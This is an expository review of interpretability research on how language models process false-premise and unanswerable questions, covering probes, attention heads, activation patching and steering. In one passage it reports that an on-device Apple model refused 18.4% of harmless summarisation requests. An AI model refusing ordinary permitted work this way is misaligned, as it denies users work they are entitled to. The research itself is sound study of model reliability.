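# False Premises Inside Language Models: Probes, Attention Heads and Steering

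## What a false-premise question is, and what can be measured inside a model

A false-premise question takes a false claim for granted. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question that assumes Albert Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he won the 1921 prize. A language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, can give the right year when asked directly but tends to repeat the wrong year when the question assumes it. Ignorance does not explain this failure, because Yuan and colleagues kept only facts that the model under test could state. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, still fell from 100% accuracy on direct questions to 24.3% on the false-premise versions.

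Linguists call a claim of this sort a presupposition, something the speaker treats as shared knowledge without stating it. A listener who hears "I have to take my dog to the vet" accepts that the speaker has a dog, which linguists call accommodation. If the dog is replaced with a penguin, as in Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, the listener is more likely to object. Accommodation keeps a conversation moving and is harmless when the claim is true, but a model that accommodates a false claim repeats the error to the user and adds an explanation. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 German prompts that wrongly placed politicians at a rival party's conference, sometimes to put on a magic show. They made the claims blatant enough that people should reject them. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected the claim in 84% of its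 responses, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, in 2.4%.

If a model can produce the right fact in one setting but not in another, something goes wrong between the stored fact and the written answer. A researcher who can read the model's internal numbers may be able to find it. Open-weight models allow this because their developers publish the trained parameters. Outsiders cannot read the internals of closed models such as GPT-4o, so almost all the evidence comes from open models, many of them small.

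### Four kinds of defective question

Studies often group false-premise questions with other questions that have no straightforward answer. The Einstein question is of the simplest kind, where known facts contradict the premise. The right reply corrects the premise, so the model needs the true fact and has to apply it to the question.

A question about an invented entity looks similar, but the model has no stored fact that contradicts the premise. The model's only clue is that the name is unfamiliar, and the name of an obscure real animal would be unfamiliar in much the same way. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for made-up answers, includes requests for information about a nonexistent animal called "Penapis lusitanica". *PhantomBench* (2026) generates such names in bulk by combining words or fragments of real terms, then discarding any result that appears in a web-scale collection of text.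 *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that respond to known or to unknown entities, and its examples include an invented "Glibberthorn plant". But it counts an entity as "known" based on whether the model gets the entity's attributes right, so a real footballer whose birthplace the model gets wrong can be classed as unknown.

In another group of studies, the model receives a passage and a question that the passage does not answer. The standard source is SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Nothing in such a question need be false. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) describes this as a case where a correct answer could exist but the evidence supplied does not determine it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses tightly matched pairs, in which the question stays the same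 but the unanswerable version replaces the crucial paragraph with a similar one that lacks the answer.

Other false-premise questions ask for impossible computations. Du and Hu use cot(−540°), which is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1"), which raises an error because integers have no startswith method. Models sometimes return 0 for the first and True for the second. These questions appeal to researchers because formal rules alone, without world knowledge, establish that the computation is impossible.

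Datasets mix these kinds of question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a set of mathematics problems that were made unanswerable in five ways. Deleting a key quantity leaves a question with missing information, while adding an unrealistic condition comes closer to a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which groups existing datasets by the reason a model should decline to answer, lists false premises separately from missing context but notes that its six categories overlap. Some of its questions fit none of the four kinds above because they have no agreed answer, such as one that Kamiński and colleagues cite, "Did we invent math or discover it?"

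Du and Hu say that researchers should not treat these types as one, and Kamiński and colleagues found that a detector trained on one type worked reliably on other datasets of that type but unreliably on different types. A result on questions like the cot(−540°) one is therefore weak evidence about false-premise questions like the Einstein one until someone tests those too.

### How common the problem is

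Yuan and colleagues take their figure for how often people ask such questions from *CREPE* (2022). For that paper, Yu, Min and colleagues collected about 8,400 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted reply and judged whether the reply exposed a false presupposition, and a third broke ties. About 25% of the questions contained a false presupposition.

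Few of the false-premise questions people actually type contain an error as simple as a wrong year. In a sample of 50, only 14% put the false claim in a clause of its own. Another 22% assumed a false link between facts, such as asking how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, which wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object. Experimenters often create false premises by swapping one name or date for another, which makes their questions cleaner than real ones.

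The 25% figure also depends on how false premises are counted and where the questions come from. Another team found 10% on the same forum because it did not count partial corrections. The share is under 5% among the Google queries in the Natural Questions dataset, which Yu and colleagues attribute to aggressive filtering. The Reddit questions date from 2019 or earlier, when people were writing for other people, not for a chatbot.

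*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple runs on its devices and lets outside developers build into apps. On 110 false-premise questions, some of them about nonexistent entities, the model invented an answer 69.1% of the time (95% interval 60.0 to 77.3), each time reporting confidence of at least 80 out of 100. It wrongly refused one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%). The answerable questions are a true-premise control, needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the false-premise questions. Three open models of similar size invented answers to between 7.3% and 26.4% of the same false-premise questions, but the comparison is loose because the auditors ran those models through a hosted service and not on a device.

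The audit's grader detected corrections by matching a fixed list of phrasings, so it could have counted a correction in unusual words as an invention. The same Apple model had a clean record on answerable questions but refused 18.4% of harmless requests to summarise a text.

Scale and extra reasoning help only modestly. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested widely deployed models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models were 2 to 11% more accurate than models without that step, but they still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false presuppositions.

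### Tokens, layers and heads

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list, called an activation or hidden state, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Yuan and colleagues write the update as

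x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

where x_l is the activation after layer l, a_l is the output of the layer's attention part and m_l is the output of its other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Since each layer only adds to what it receives, researchers picture a single stream of numbers running from the first layer to the last, and they call it the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It writes one, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation.

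The MLP works on each token's position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, through many small units called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The wrong year in the Einstein question can therefore affect what the model writes afterwards only through heads that carry information forward from the token "1920". The output a_l is the sum of what the layer's heads produce, so a researcher can alter one head's output without altering the others in that layer.

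### Reading, swapping and pushing

Researchers usually read an activation with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a probability, p = sigmoid(θ·x), where x is the activation and θ the weights. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on examples it has not seen. Many report the score as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also matters where they take the reading. Kamiński and colleagues read at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, read after a complete question and answer, with one probe for each attention head of Meta's LLaMA-7B. The probe on the best head separated true answers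 from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, while those on many other heads did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. Du and Hu say of their own work that a direction in the activations can track whether a question has an answer without affecting what the model writes. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

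Activation patching tests a component's effect by replacing its activation in one run of the model with its activation from a run on a different prompt, then measuring how the output changes. Yuan and colleagues ran the Einstein type of question once as written and once with the false year replaced by "XX". They then reran the original question with a single head's output taken from the "XX" run and every other head held at its original value. If the right answer becomes more probable, that head was helping to suppress it. Mean ablation, a cruder variant, replaces the head's output with an average. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies both methods to each of 1,024 heads, one at a time, in two trained versions of a model, one dense and one 75% sparse. The ten most influential heads in one version barely overlapped with the ten in the other, so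 a list of influential heads from one model may not apply to another.

Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's activations at every step while the model writes. The usual reference point is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues built on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They ranked all attention heads by probe accuracy and kept the best 48. For each of these, they defined the "truthful" direction as the line from the head's average activation over false answers to its average over true ones. While the model wrote, they shifted each chosen head along its direction by 15 times the usual spread of its activations.

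On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised the benchmark's main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. That score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the truthful direction raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. The random direction is an important control because any large enough push will disturb a model, so only the difference from a random push is evidence for the truthful direction. The result shows that later layers respond when activations are shifted along this direction, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. Li and colleagues make no claim to understand what ITI does to the model's internal representations.

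As the intervention grew stronger, the combined score rose and then fell, because the model increasingly declined to comment. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, scored higher than ITI on LLaMA-7B (49.5% against 43.5%), and the two together reached 51.4%. On other datasets, ITI with the same directions and settings brought small improvements, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

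ITI worked less well on false-premise questions. Yuan and colleagues used it as a baseline and counted an answer as correct if it contained the true fact. On questions about films, ITI raised accuracy by 13 points in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but lowered it by 7 points in the 7-billion-parameter version. On questions about prizes, it raised accuracy by 1 point in the larger model and 9 points in the smaller.

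## Probes that detect unanswerable questions the model goes on to answer

To show that a model answers a question despite having the information it needs to decline it, researchers train a probe to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones and record the model's replies to the same questions. In an experiment on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe identified nearly all the unanswerable questions, but the model declined only about a quarter of them.

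### Training a probe

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a typical training routine, which saves the activation of the last prompt token at every layer for each labelled question (29 lists of 2,048 numbers) and then fits a separate probe to each layer. Researchers often use this token because its activation can draw on the whole prompt but can't be affected by anything the model writes afterwards.

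The probe has the form given earlier, with a constant b added:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation and w the weights. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as the probability that the question is unanswerable.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two unanswerable training questions sit at (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two answerable ones at (1, 3) and (2, 4). With all weights at zero, the probe gives every question p = 0.5. Fitting reduces the average loss, −log(probability given to the right label), which starts at 0.693. The slope of this loss with respect to the weights is the average of (p − y)h, where h is the activation and y is 1 for unanswerable questions and 0 for answerable ones. Here the slope is (−0.5, 0.5). One full step against it gives weights w = (0.5, −0.5), and the bias b stays at 0 because its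 slope, the average of p − y, is 0. Both unanswerable questions now score p = 0.73 and both answerable ones 0.27, and the average loss falls to 0.313. Further steps would push the scores towards 1 and 0, and most researchers penalise large weights to limit this.

Two new unanswerable questions at (4, 1) and (3.5, 2.5) score 0.82 and 0.62, and two new answerable ones at (1, 2) and (3, 2.6) score 0.38 and 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe wrongly flags the last one as unanswerable. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, is (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, because both unanswerable questions outscore both answerable ones. With a cut-off of 0.6, it would have classified all four correctly. A probe can therefore rank new questions well and still misclassify many of them until someone resets the cut-off.

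Real activations have thousands of numbers, often more than there are training questions. A probe with that many weights can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so only held-out scores count. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also compresses each activation to 16 numbers before fitting the probe, and computes the compression from the training questions alone so that no information leaks from the test set.

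A simpler method is to subtract one class average from the other, with no fitting. In the example, the unanswerable average (3.5, 1.5) minus the answerable average (1.5, 3.5) gives (2, −2), which points the same way as the fitted weights. On real data the two directions differ, and the difference of means sometimes generalizes better to new questions.

### Answers missing from the passage

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of what a probe detects with what the model replies. The researchers gave three instruction-tuned models a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer. Some questions came from SQuAD 2.0. Others came from Natural Questions and from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need facts from several paragraphs. The researchers made unanswerable versions of these by supplying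 a similar paragraph that lacked the answer. All the unanswerable questions are of the missing-answer kind.

They trained their probe on the last layer at the first token the model generated, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions per dataset. They scored both the probe and the model's replies by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that were flagged. A reply counted as flagging a question if it declined to answer.

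| Model (parameters) | Dataset | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, prompt with hint | Probe, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl (11B) | SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| | Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| | Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
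| | Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

Under the plain prompt, the probe beat the model's own replies in every case, by at least 39 points. Probes on the first layer, where an activation does not yet reflect the surrounding text, scored no higher than 48.4. However, F1 can overstate a detector's performance when most questions are unanswerable. In the Natural Questions test set, 7,719 of 11,208 questions were unanswerable, so a detector that flagged every question would have scored 81.6, only a few points below the probes. On SQuAD 2.0, the same detector would have scored 66.7, clearly below the probes.

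Adding a line to the prompt about what to do if the question has no answer (the "hint" column) raised the replies' scores roughly to the level of the probe's, and slightly above it on SQuAD 2.0. These models could use the information once they were told they could decline to answer. The hint also lowered exact-match scores on answerable questions by 7.1% on average.

Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probe detects. They computed the smallest change to Flan-UL2's last-layer activations that would stop any linear probe from telling answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions, and applied it as the model generated its first token. The F1 of the replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model declined less accurately. Exact match on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, which suggests that some of the F1 drop may come from general damage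 to the model. The test covered only one model and one dataset.

Slobodkin and colleagues found that these probes scored lower when trained on one dataset and tested on another, though still well above the first-layer baseline. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, measured this drop in two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed difference-of-means directions at each layer and at several tokens after the question. They then added each direction to the activations and kept the one that most raised the chance of the model beginning the word "unanswerable". The selected directions came from near the middle layers.

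On the dataset it came from, the chosen direction detected slightly fewer unanswerable questions than a fitted logistic probe (83.6% against 87% in Llama). On other datasets, the logistic probe's detection rate dropped by 30.2% on average and the direction's by 7.4%. Lavi and colleagues reviewed the direction's mistakes and judged that the dataset's label was wrong in 26% of them.

### Maths and code with no possible answer

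Newer and larger models show a similar signal for impossible computations such as cot(−540°). Du and Hu built 800 pairs of maths prompts in 16 categories and 800 pairs of Python prompts in eight categories. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of operation, but only one has a valid result. Prompt length separates the two classes no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

They tested 11 models, from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, reading activations at the last prompt token from one layer near the middle of each model. They first found the 100 directions along which the answerable training prompts vary most and removed them from every activation, reasoning that these mostly reflect topic and phrasing. They then computed a difference of means from what remained, called the "recognition direction", and scored each test prompt by how closely its activation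 aligned with that direction. The AUROC averaged 0.939 over all 22 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.841 for SmolLM2 on code to 0.993 for Qwen3-32B on maths. Without the removal step, it averaged 0.907.

Four of the models also generated replies to about 50 impossible prompts from each dataset. Du and Hu's labels classed 202 of 386 usable replies as answering as if the computation were possible, though an AI system assigned most of the labels and a person only partly checked them. The rest recognised the problem in some form, for example by naming the Python error. None used stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot answer".

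Du and Hu attribute the failures to routing: the model's activations carry a trace that cot(−540°) is undefined, but the processing that produces refusals depends on something else. They distinguish this from an encoding failure, in which the activations would carry no such trace and later processing would have nothing to act on. They think the refusals come from the mechanism chat models use to turn down harmful requests, which earlier research traced to a single direction in the model's activations. They rebuilt that direction for each model by subtracting the average activation over 50 harmless prompts from the average over 50 harmful ones.

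They compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the two-number example, (1, −1) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0, so moving an activation along one does not change its reading on the other. The cosine between the recognition and safety-refusal directions averaged 0.087 and never exceeded 0.130, which suggests that an activation pointing strongly towards "impossible" gets almost no push towards "refuse".

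A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, since almost any two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, and impossible questions are not usually harmful. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction from the models' behaviour, taking the average activation for impossible prompts where a model noticed the problem minus the average for those it answered. This direction's cosine averaged 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. So the recognition signal is related to whether a model points out the problem, and the refusal mechanism seems to have little to do with it.

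The near-zero cosine also depends on removing those 100 directions first. On the full activations the average rises to 0.240, and for Gemma-3-4B on code it reaches 0.781. The safety direction alone separated impossible maths prompts from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.834. Du and Hu attribute about four-fifths of the full overlap to features that answerable prompts share, such as topic and format. That may be right, but a model's later layers receive the full activation, so "nearly orthogonal" describes the signal left after the 100 directions are removed better than the signal available to the model.

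The routing account looks weakest on its own leading examples. Du and Hu broke the scores down by category for eight models. Division by zero in the maths set is almost perfectly detectable, with AUROCs from 0.970 to 1.000. The range is 0.674 to 0.870 for undefined trigonometric values, the category of cot(−540°), and 0.625 to 0.892 for missing Python methods, the category of (1).startswith("1"). A probe fitted to one category might do better than a direction shared by all of them, but on these numbers some of the confident wrong answers could be failures to detect the problem.

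The two directions were already separate before post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across six pairs of models from before and after post-training, the cosine between the directions changed by 0.037 on average, and the recognition direction already detected impossible maths in the earlier versions with an average AUROC of 0.977. Post-training apparently gave the models a way to refuse harmful requests without connecting the older signal to it. The signal can still affect what models write, since adding the recognition direction while some of them generated text changed how often they pointed out the problem.

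### Counting the flagged questions that Llama answered

A small experiment published as a blog post in 2026 reports both measurements for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions, of which about 2,340 are answerable trivia questions and about 1,030 are subjective, hypothetical, about the future or self-contradictory. Most of the unanswerable questions fall outside the four kinds of defective question, although the self-contradictory ones resemble questions with false premises.

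The author trained a probe at every layer on the last prompt token. The best, at layer 15 of 32, reached 97.4% balanced accuracy on held-out questions. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, classified each of Llama's replies by whether it declined to answer. By that measure, Llama declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

These two figures imply that Llama answered at least 70.4% of the unanswerable questions even though the probe flagged them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a score of 97.4% means it missed at most 5.2% of the unanswerable ones. Llama answered 75.6% of the unanswerable questions. If those included every question the probe missed, the remaining 70.4% were flagged and answered. If the probe's error rate were the same on both classes, the minimum would be 73%.

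Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, provides independent support for the probe result. A probe trained on the same model with 300 SelfAware questions reached an AUROC of 0.99, though a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. The evidence about abstention is weaker. The blog post reports a hand check of only 15 of the judge's verdicts. According to the same judge, Llama also declined 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), a higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. Either Llama's decision to decline was almost unrelated to whether the question had an answer, or the judge was counting something else, such as a model admitting that it did not know a piece of trivia.

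If a model fails to decline purely because of routing, the questions it wrongly answers should look as unanswerable internally as the ones it declines. They did in the Llama experiment. On the difference-of-means direction, where lower scores mean more unanswerable, the wrongly answered questions averaged −1.82 and the declined ones −1.47, a small gap compared with the spread of about 1 within each group.

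The other two experiments suggest the opposite. In Slobodkin and colleagues' plots of Flan-UL2 and related models, the wrongly answered questions lie between the answerable ones and those the model correctly declined. In Du and Hu's models, the positive cosine of 0.40 means that prompts where the model noticed the problem tended to lie further along the recognition direction. A weaker internal signal would then explain some of the failures, and saying that "the model knew and answered anyway" would be an overstatement for those questions. Du and Hu use "knows" only as shorthand for a signal that a linear probe can read.

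### Probes trained on false premises

Very few researchers have trained a probe on questions whose premise is factually false, and Wagner's work is the clearest example. He took 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions from CREPE, Yu and colleagues' collection of Reddit questions, and ran them through five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The probe read the last prompt token at one of three depths, which he chose using questions that were not in the test set.

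| How the premise is judged | AUROC on CREPE, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its own answer (trained readout) | 0.50–0.58 |
| Classifier that sees only the question's words | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Logistic probe on activations | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means on activations | 0.74–0.78 |

The same procedure gave 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware. The internal signal is therefore much weaker for false premises from real people, though it still works better than asking the model directly. The models' confidence did not help identify unsound questions, because they answered them about as confidently as sound ones. But when Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented countries, the model's confidence alone separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the SelfAware probe.

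An AUROC in the low 0.70s is of limited practical use. Wagner looked for a threshold that would keep the share of false-premise questions the model answers below 15%. On the four models where he could certify one, the model could answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions with that threshold.

The probe did help when he used it to decide which prompt the model received. On 120 sound and 120 false-premise questions, Llama 3.1 8B contested none of the false premises by default, but the default prompt asked for an answer "in a few words" with a limit of 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a correction. When told to point out any false assumption, Llama contested 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, for instance by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic.

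Wagner then added the instruction only to the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspect. Llama contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Adding the instruction to a random 35% of questions gave 26% and 20%, so the improvement came from using the probe to select questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly the same result, 41% and 16%.

Contesting a premise is also easier than correcting it. When every question included the instruction, an automatic comparison found that Llama's correction matched CREPE's reference correction for 47% of the false-premise questions, and Qwen's for 61%. Some of the rest were confident new errors, and some were probably good corrections that the comparison missed because of their wording.

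Apart from Wagner's, the evidence on false premises comes from probes trained on other kinds of questions. Lavi and colleagues report that directions derived from questions with missing answers carry over to CREPE. In Wagner's models, a probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, close to the score of a logistic probe trained on CREPE itself.

Du and Hu tested their maths direction on FalseQA, a set of 2,365 false-premise questions from *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). People wrote the questions, each with a corrected version. After cleaning, Du and Hu used 687 false-premise questions and 687 sound ones. Across eight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, so the direction hardly worked in some models and worked well in others. FalseQA's questions tend to be absurd, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", and an absurd premise may be easier to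 detect than one that dates a prize a year too early.

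## What a probe's success does and does not show

If a probe can separate false-premise questions from sound ones, the model's activations differ between the two groups. Researchers have to rule out other differences between the groups before concluding that the model represents the premise as false. False-premise questions may involve less familiar subjects, trigger stored associations less strongly or use unusual wording, and a probe can score well by detecting any of these.

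### Why a probe can outscore the model's answers

The usual argument for hidden knowledge starts from a probe that gets more questions right than the model does. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the two in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older open models. They took the model's answer to be the one it gave the higher probability, and they trained a linear probe on the last layer to estimate whether a given question-and-answer pair was correct. In GPT-J, the probe's lead ranged from 0.7 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, to 20.6 points on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe scored 71.0% and the model 50.4%.

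Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was. If a model represented the right answer internally but gave a different one, the probe should be confidently right where the query is confidently wrong. They found a substantial number of such cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, at least one method had low confidence. For example, a model might be confident in a wrong answer while the probe gave the right one a probability just above 50%. This counts as a correct answer for the probe, but it is poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

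Some of the probe's lead also came from its training on labelled examples, which the model had not received. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, querying it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and by 4.0 points on CREAK. The probe kept a lead of 1.7 points on BoolQ. Liu's team used one prompt wording per experiment and thought better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK. Similarly, Slobodkin and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt raised their models' replies to roughly the probe's level.

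A probe's confidence matters for false premises too. Counts of questions that a probe flags but the model still answers, like the one for Llama 3.1 8B, give a barely flagged question the same weight as a confidently flagged one.

### Recalling a fact and getting it right

A model can get a fact wrong by relying on an association it has learned. Barack Obama worked in Chicago and was born in Honolulu, but a model that strongly associates him with Chicago may give that city as the answer to both questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that the hidden states of such an error look like those of a correct answer, because both come from the same recall process.

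Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts about facts from Wikidata, an open database. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, meaning that the error depended on what the model had stored about the subject. The other errors were "unassociated", closer to guesses. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained detectors to separate each type of error from correct answers.

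| What the detector uses (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.63 and 0.92 at the last token. A detector that scores well on a mixture of errors may therefore be detecting mostly the guesses.

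This result follows partly from the sorting rule, which defines associated errors as those in which information flows strongly from the subject, as it does in correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention measurements. As a separate check, they corrupted the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, which disrupted associated errors much as it did correct answers. Scores of 0.65 and 0.69 are also above chance, so the activations may contain a little information about correctness.

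Associated errors are most common where a model knows a lot. They made up about 29% of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with about 1% on the least viewed. A premise that gets the year of Einstein's prize wrong by one still links a very famous person to something the model strongly associates with him, so it may well trigger ordinary recall. This is an extrapolation, because Cheang and colleagues did not test questions with false premises.

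There is some evidence of a more general signal for correctness. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used a difference of means from activations on trivia questions, taken before the model answered, to predict whether its answer would be correct. The direction carried over to most other datasets better than the baseline methods did. But recall could also produce this signal. Llama 3 8B answered 52% of Cheang and colleagues' prompts correctly for the most viewed subjects and 5% for the least viewed, so a probe that measured only the strength of recall would predict correctness fairly well. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems where recalling facts helps little, the direction stayed near chance however many examples the researchers used.

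### Famous, obscure and invented names

Probes can detect a model's familiarity with a name more easily than the accuracy of what it writes about that name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026) compares the two in four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Each prompt asked in Polish for one sentence on who or what the name was.

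A linear probe on the last prompt token separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model. Even an untrained measure, the concentration of activity in an MLP layer, reached 0.95 or more. The odd look of some invented names doesn't explain the result, because the probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (0.998 to 1.000). It also separated obscure athletes from invented ones (0.82 to 0.91), so the activations for invented names differed somewhat from those for obscure real names.

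The models' answers were much less reliable than these scores might suggest. Each model answered five times about each of 42 famous athletes. A strict AI judge accepted all five answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the athletes, from the smallest model to the largest, and a more lenient judge did so for 6, 16, 24 and 33. In a typical error, a model credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once.

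The probe's AUROC for separating famous athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong ranged from 0.58 in one test of the smallest model to 0.93 in one test of the largest. With only 42 athletes, even the higher figure is only suggestive. Disagreement among five sampled answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87, but that comparison also included obscure and invented athletes, so familiarity could account for part of the score.

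A familiarity signal therefore helps with invented names but not with the Einstein question, where every name is famous and only the year is wrong. A familiarity detector could get a good average score on a dataset that mixes invented names with wrong dates, yet miss every wrong date.

### Controls for luck and wording

Researchers use control labels to measure how well a probe would score if there were nothing to find. They shuffle the real labels, then train and select the probe exactly as before. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores pushes the result above the 0.5 expected by chance. In the Bielik experiments, with 84 names per comparison, 5% of the shuffled runs scored above a threshold of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model.

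This floor applies only to the experiment it was calculated for. Wagner's AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78 on false premises from Reddit would look unimpressive against it, but his own floor should be much closer to 0.5, because he had about twelve times as many questions and far fewer layers to choose from.

A text-only baseline is a classifier that sees the question but none of the model's activations, so its performance doesn't depend on what the model knows. On SelfAware, such a classifier came within 0.12 of Wagner's probe, so only that gap is evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary. Even the number of tokens in an athlete's name separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 in the two smaller Bielik models. A probe that beats a text-only baseline could still depend on wording, because a simple classifier misses subtler patterns.

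Held-out templates check whether a probe depends on the wording of its training prompts by testing it on a sentence frame that was not among them. The Bielik prompts used "Who is...?" for people and "What is...?" for cities. Probes trained on athletes, writers or musicians worked almost as well on the other two groups (0.985 to 0.998), but one trained on cities scored 0.64 on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model. The drop could have come from the change of subject or from the change between "What" and "Who".

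To test whether wording explained the drop in scores between topics, the researcher asked about cities and writers again, using the same neutral frame for both, "What do you know about...?". Probes trained on writers now scored 0.999 or better on cities in all four models. Probes trained on cities still dropped on writers, to 0.82 in the largest model, so wording did not fully explain the drop.

### New phrasing and new subjects

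Negation tests whether a probe responds to truth or to associated words. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of these statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked false statements above true ones almost every time, with an AUROC of about 0. A probe that detected associated words would do the same, since "Paris is not in France" contains associated words but is false. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms.

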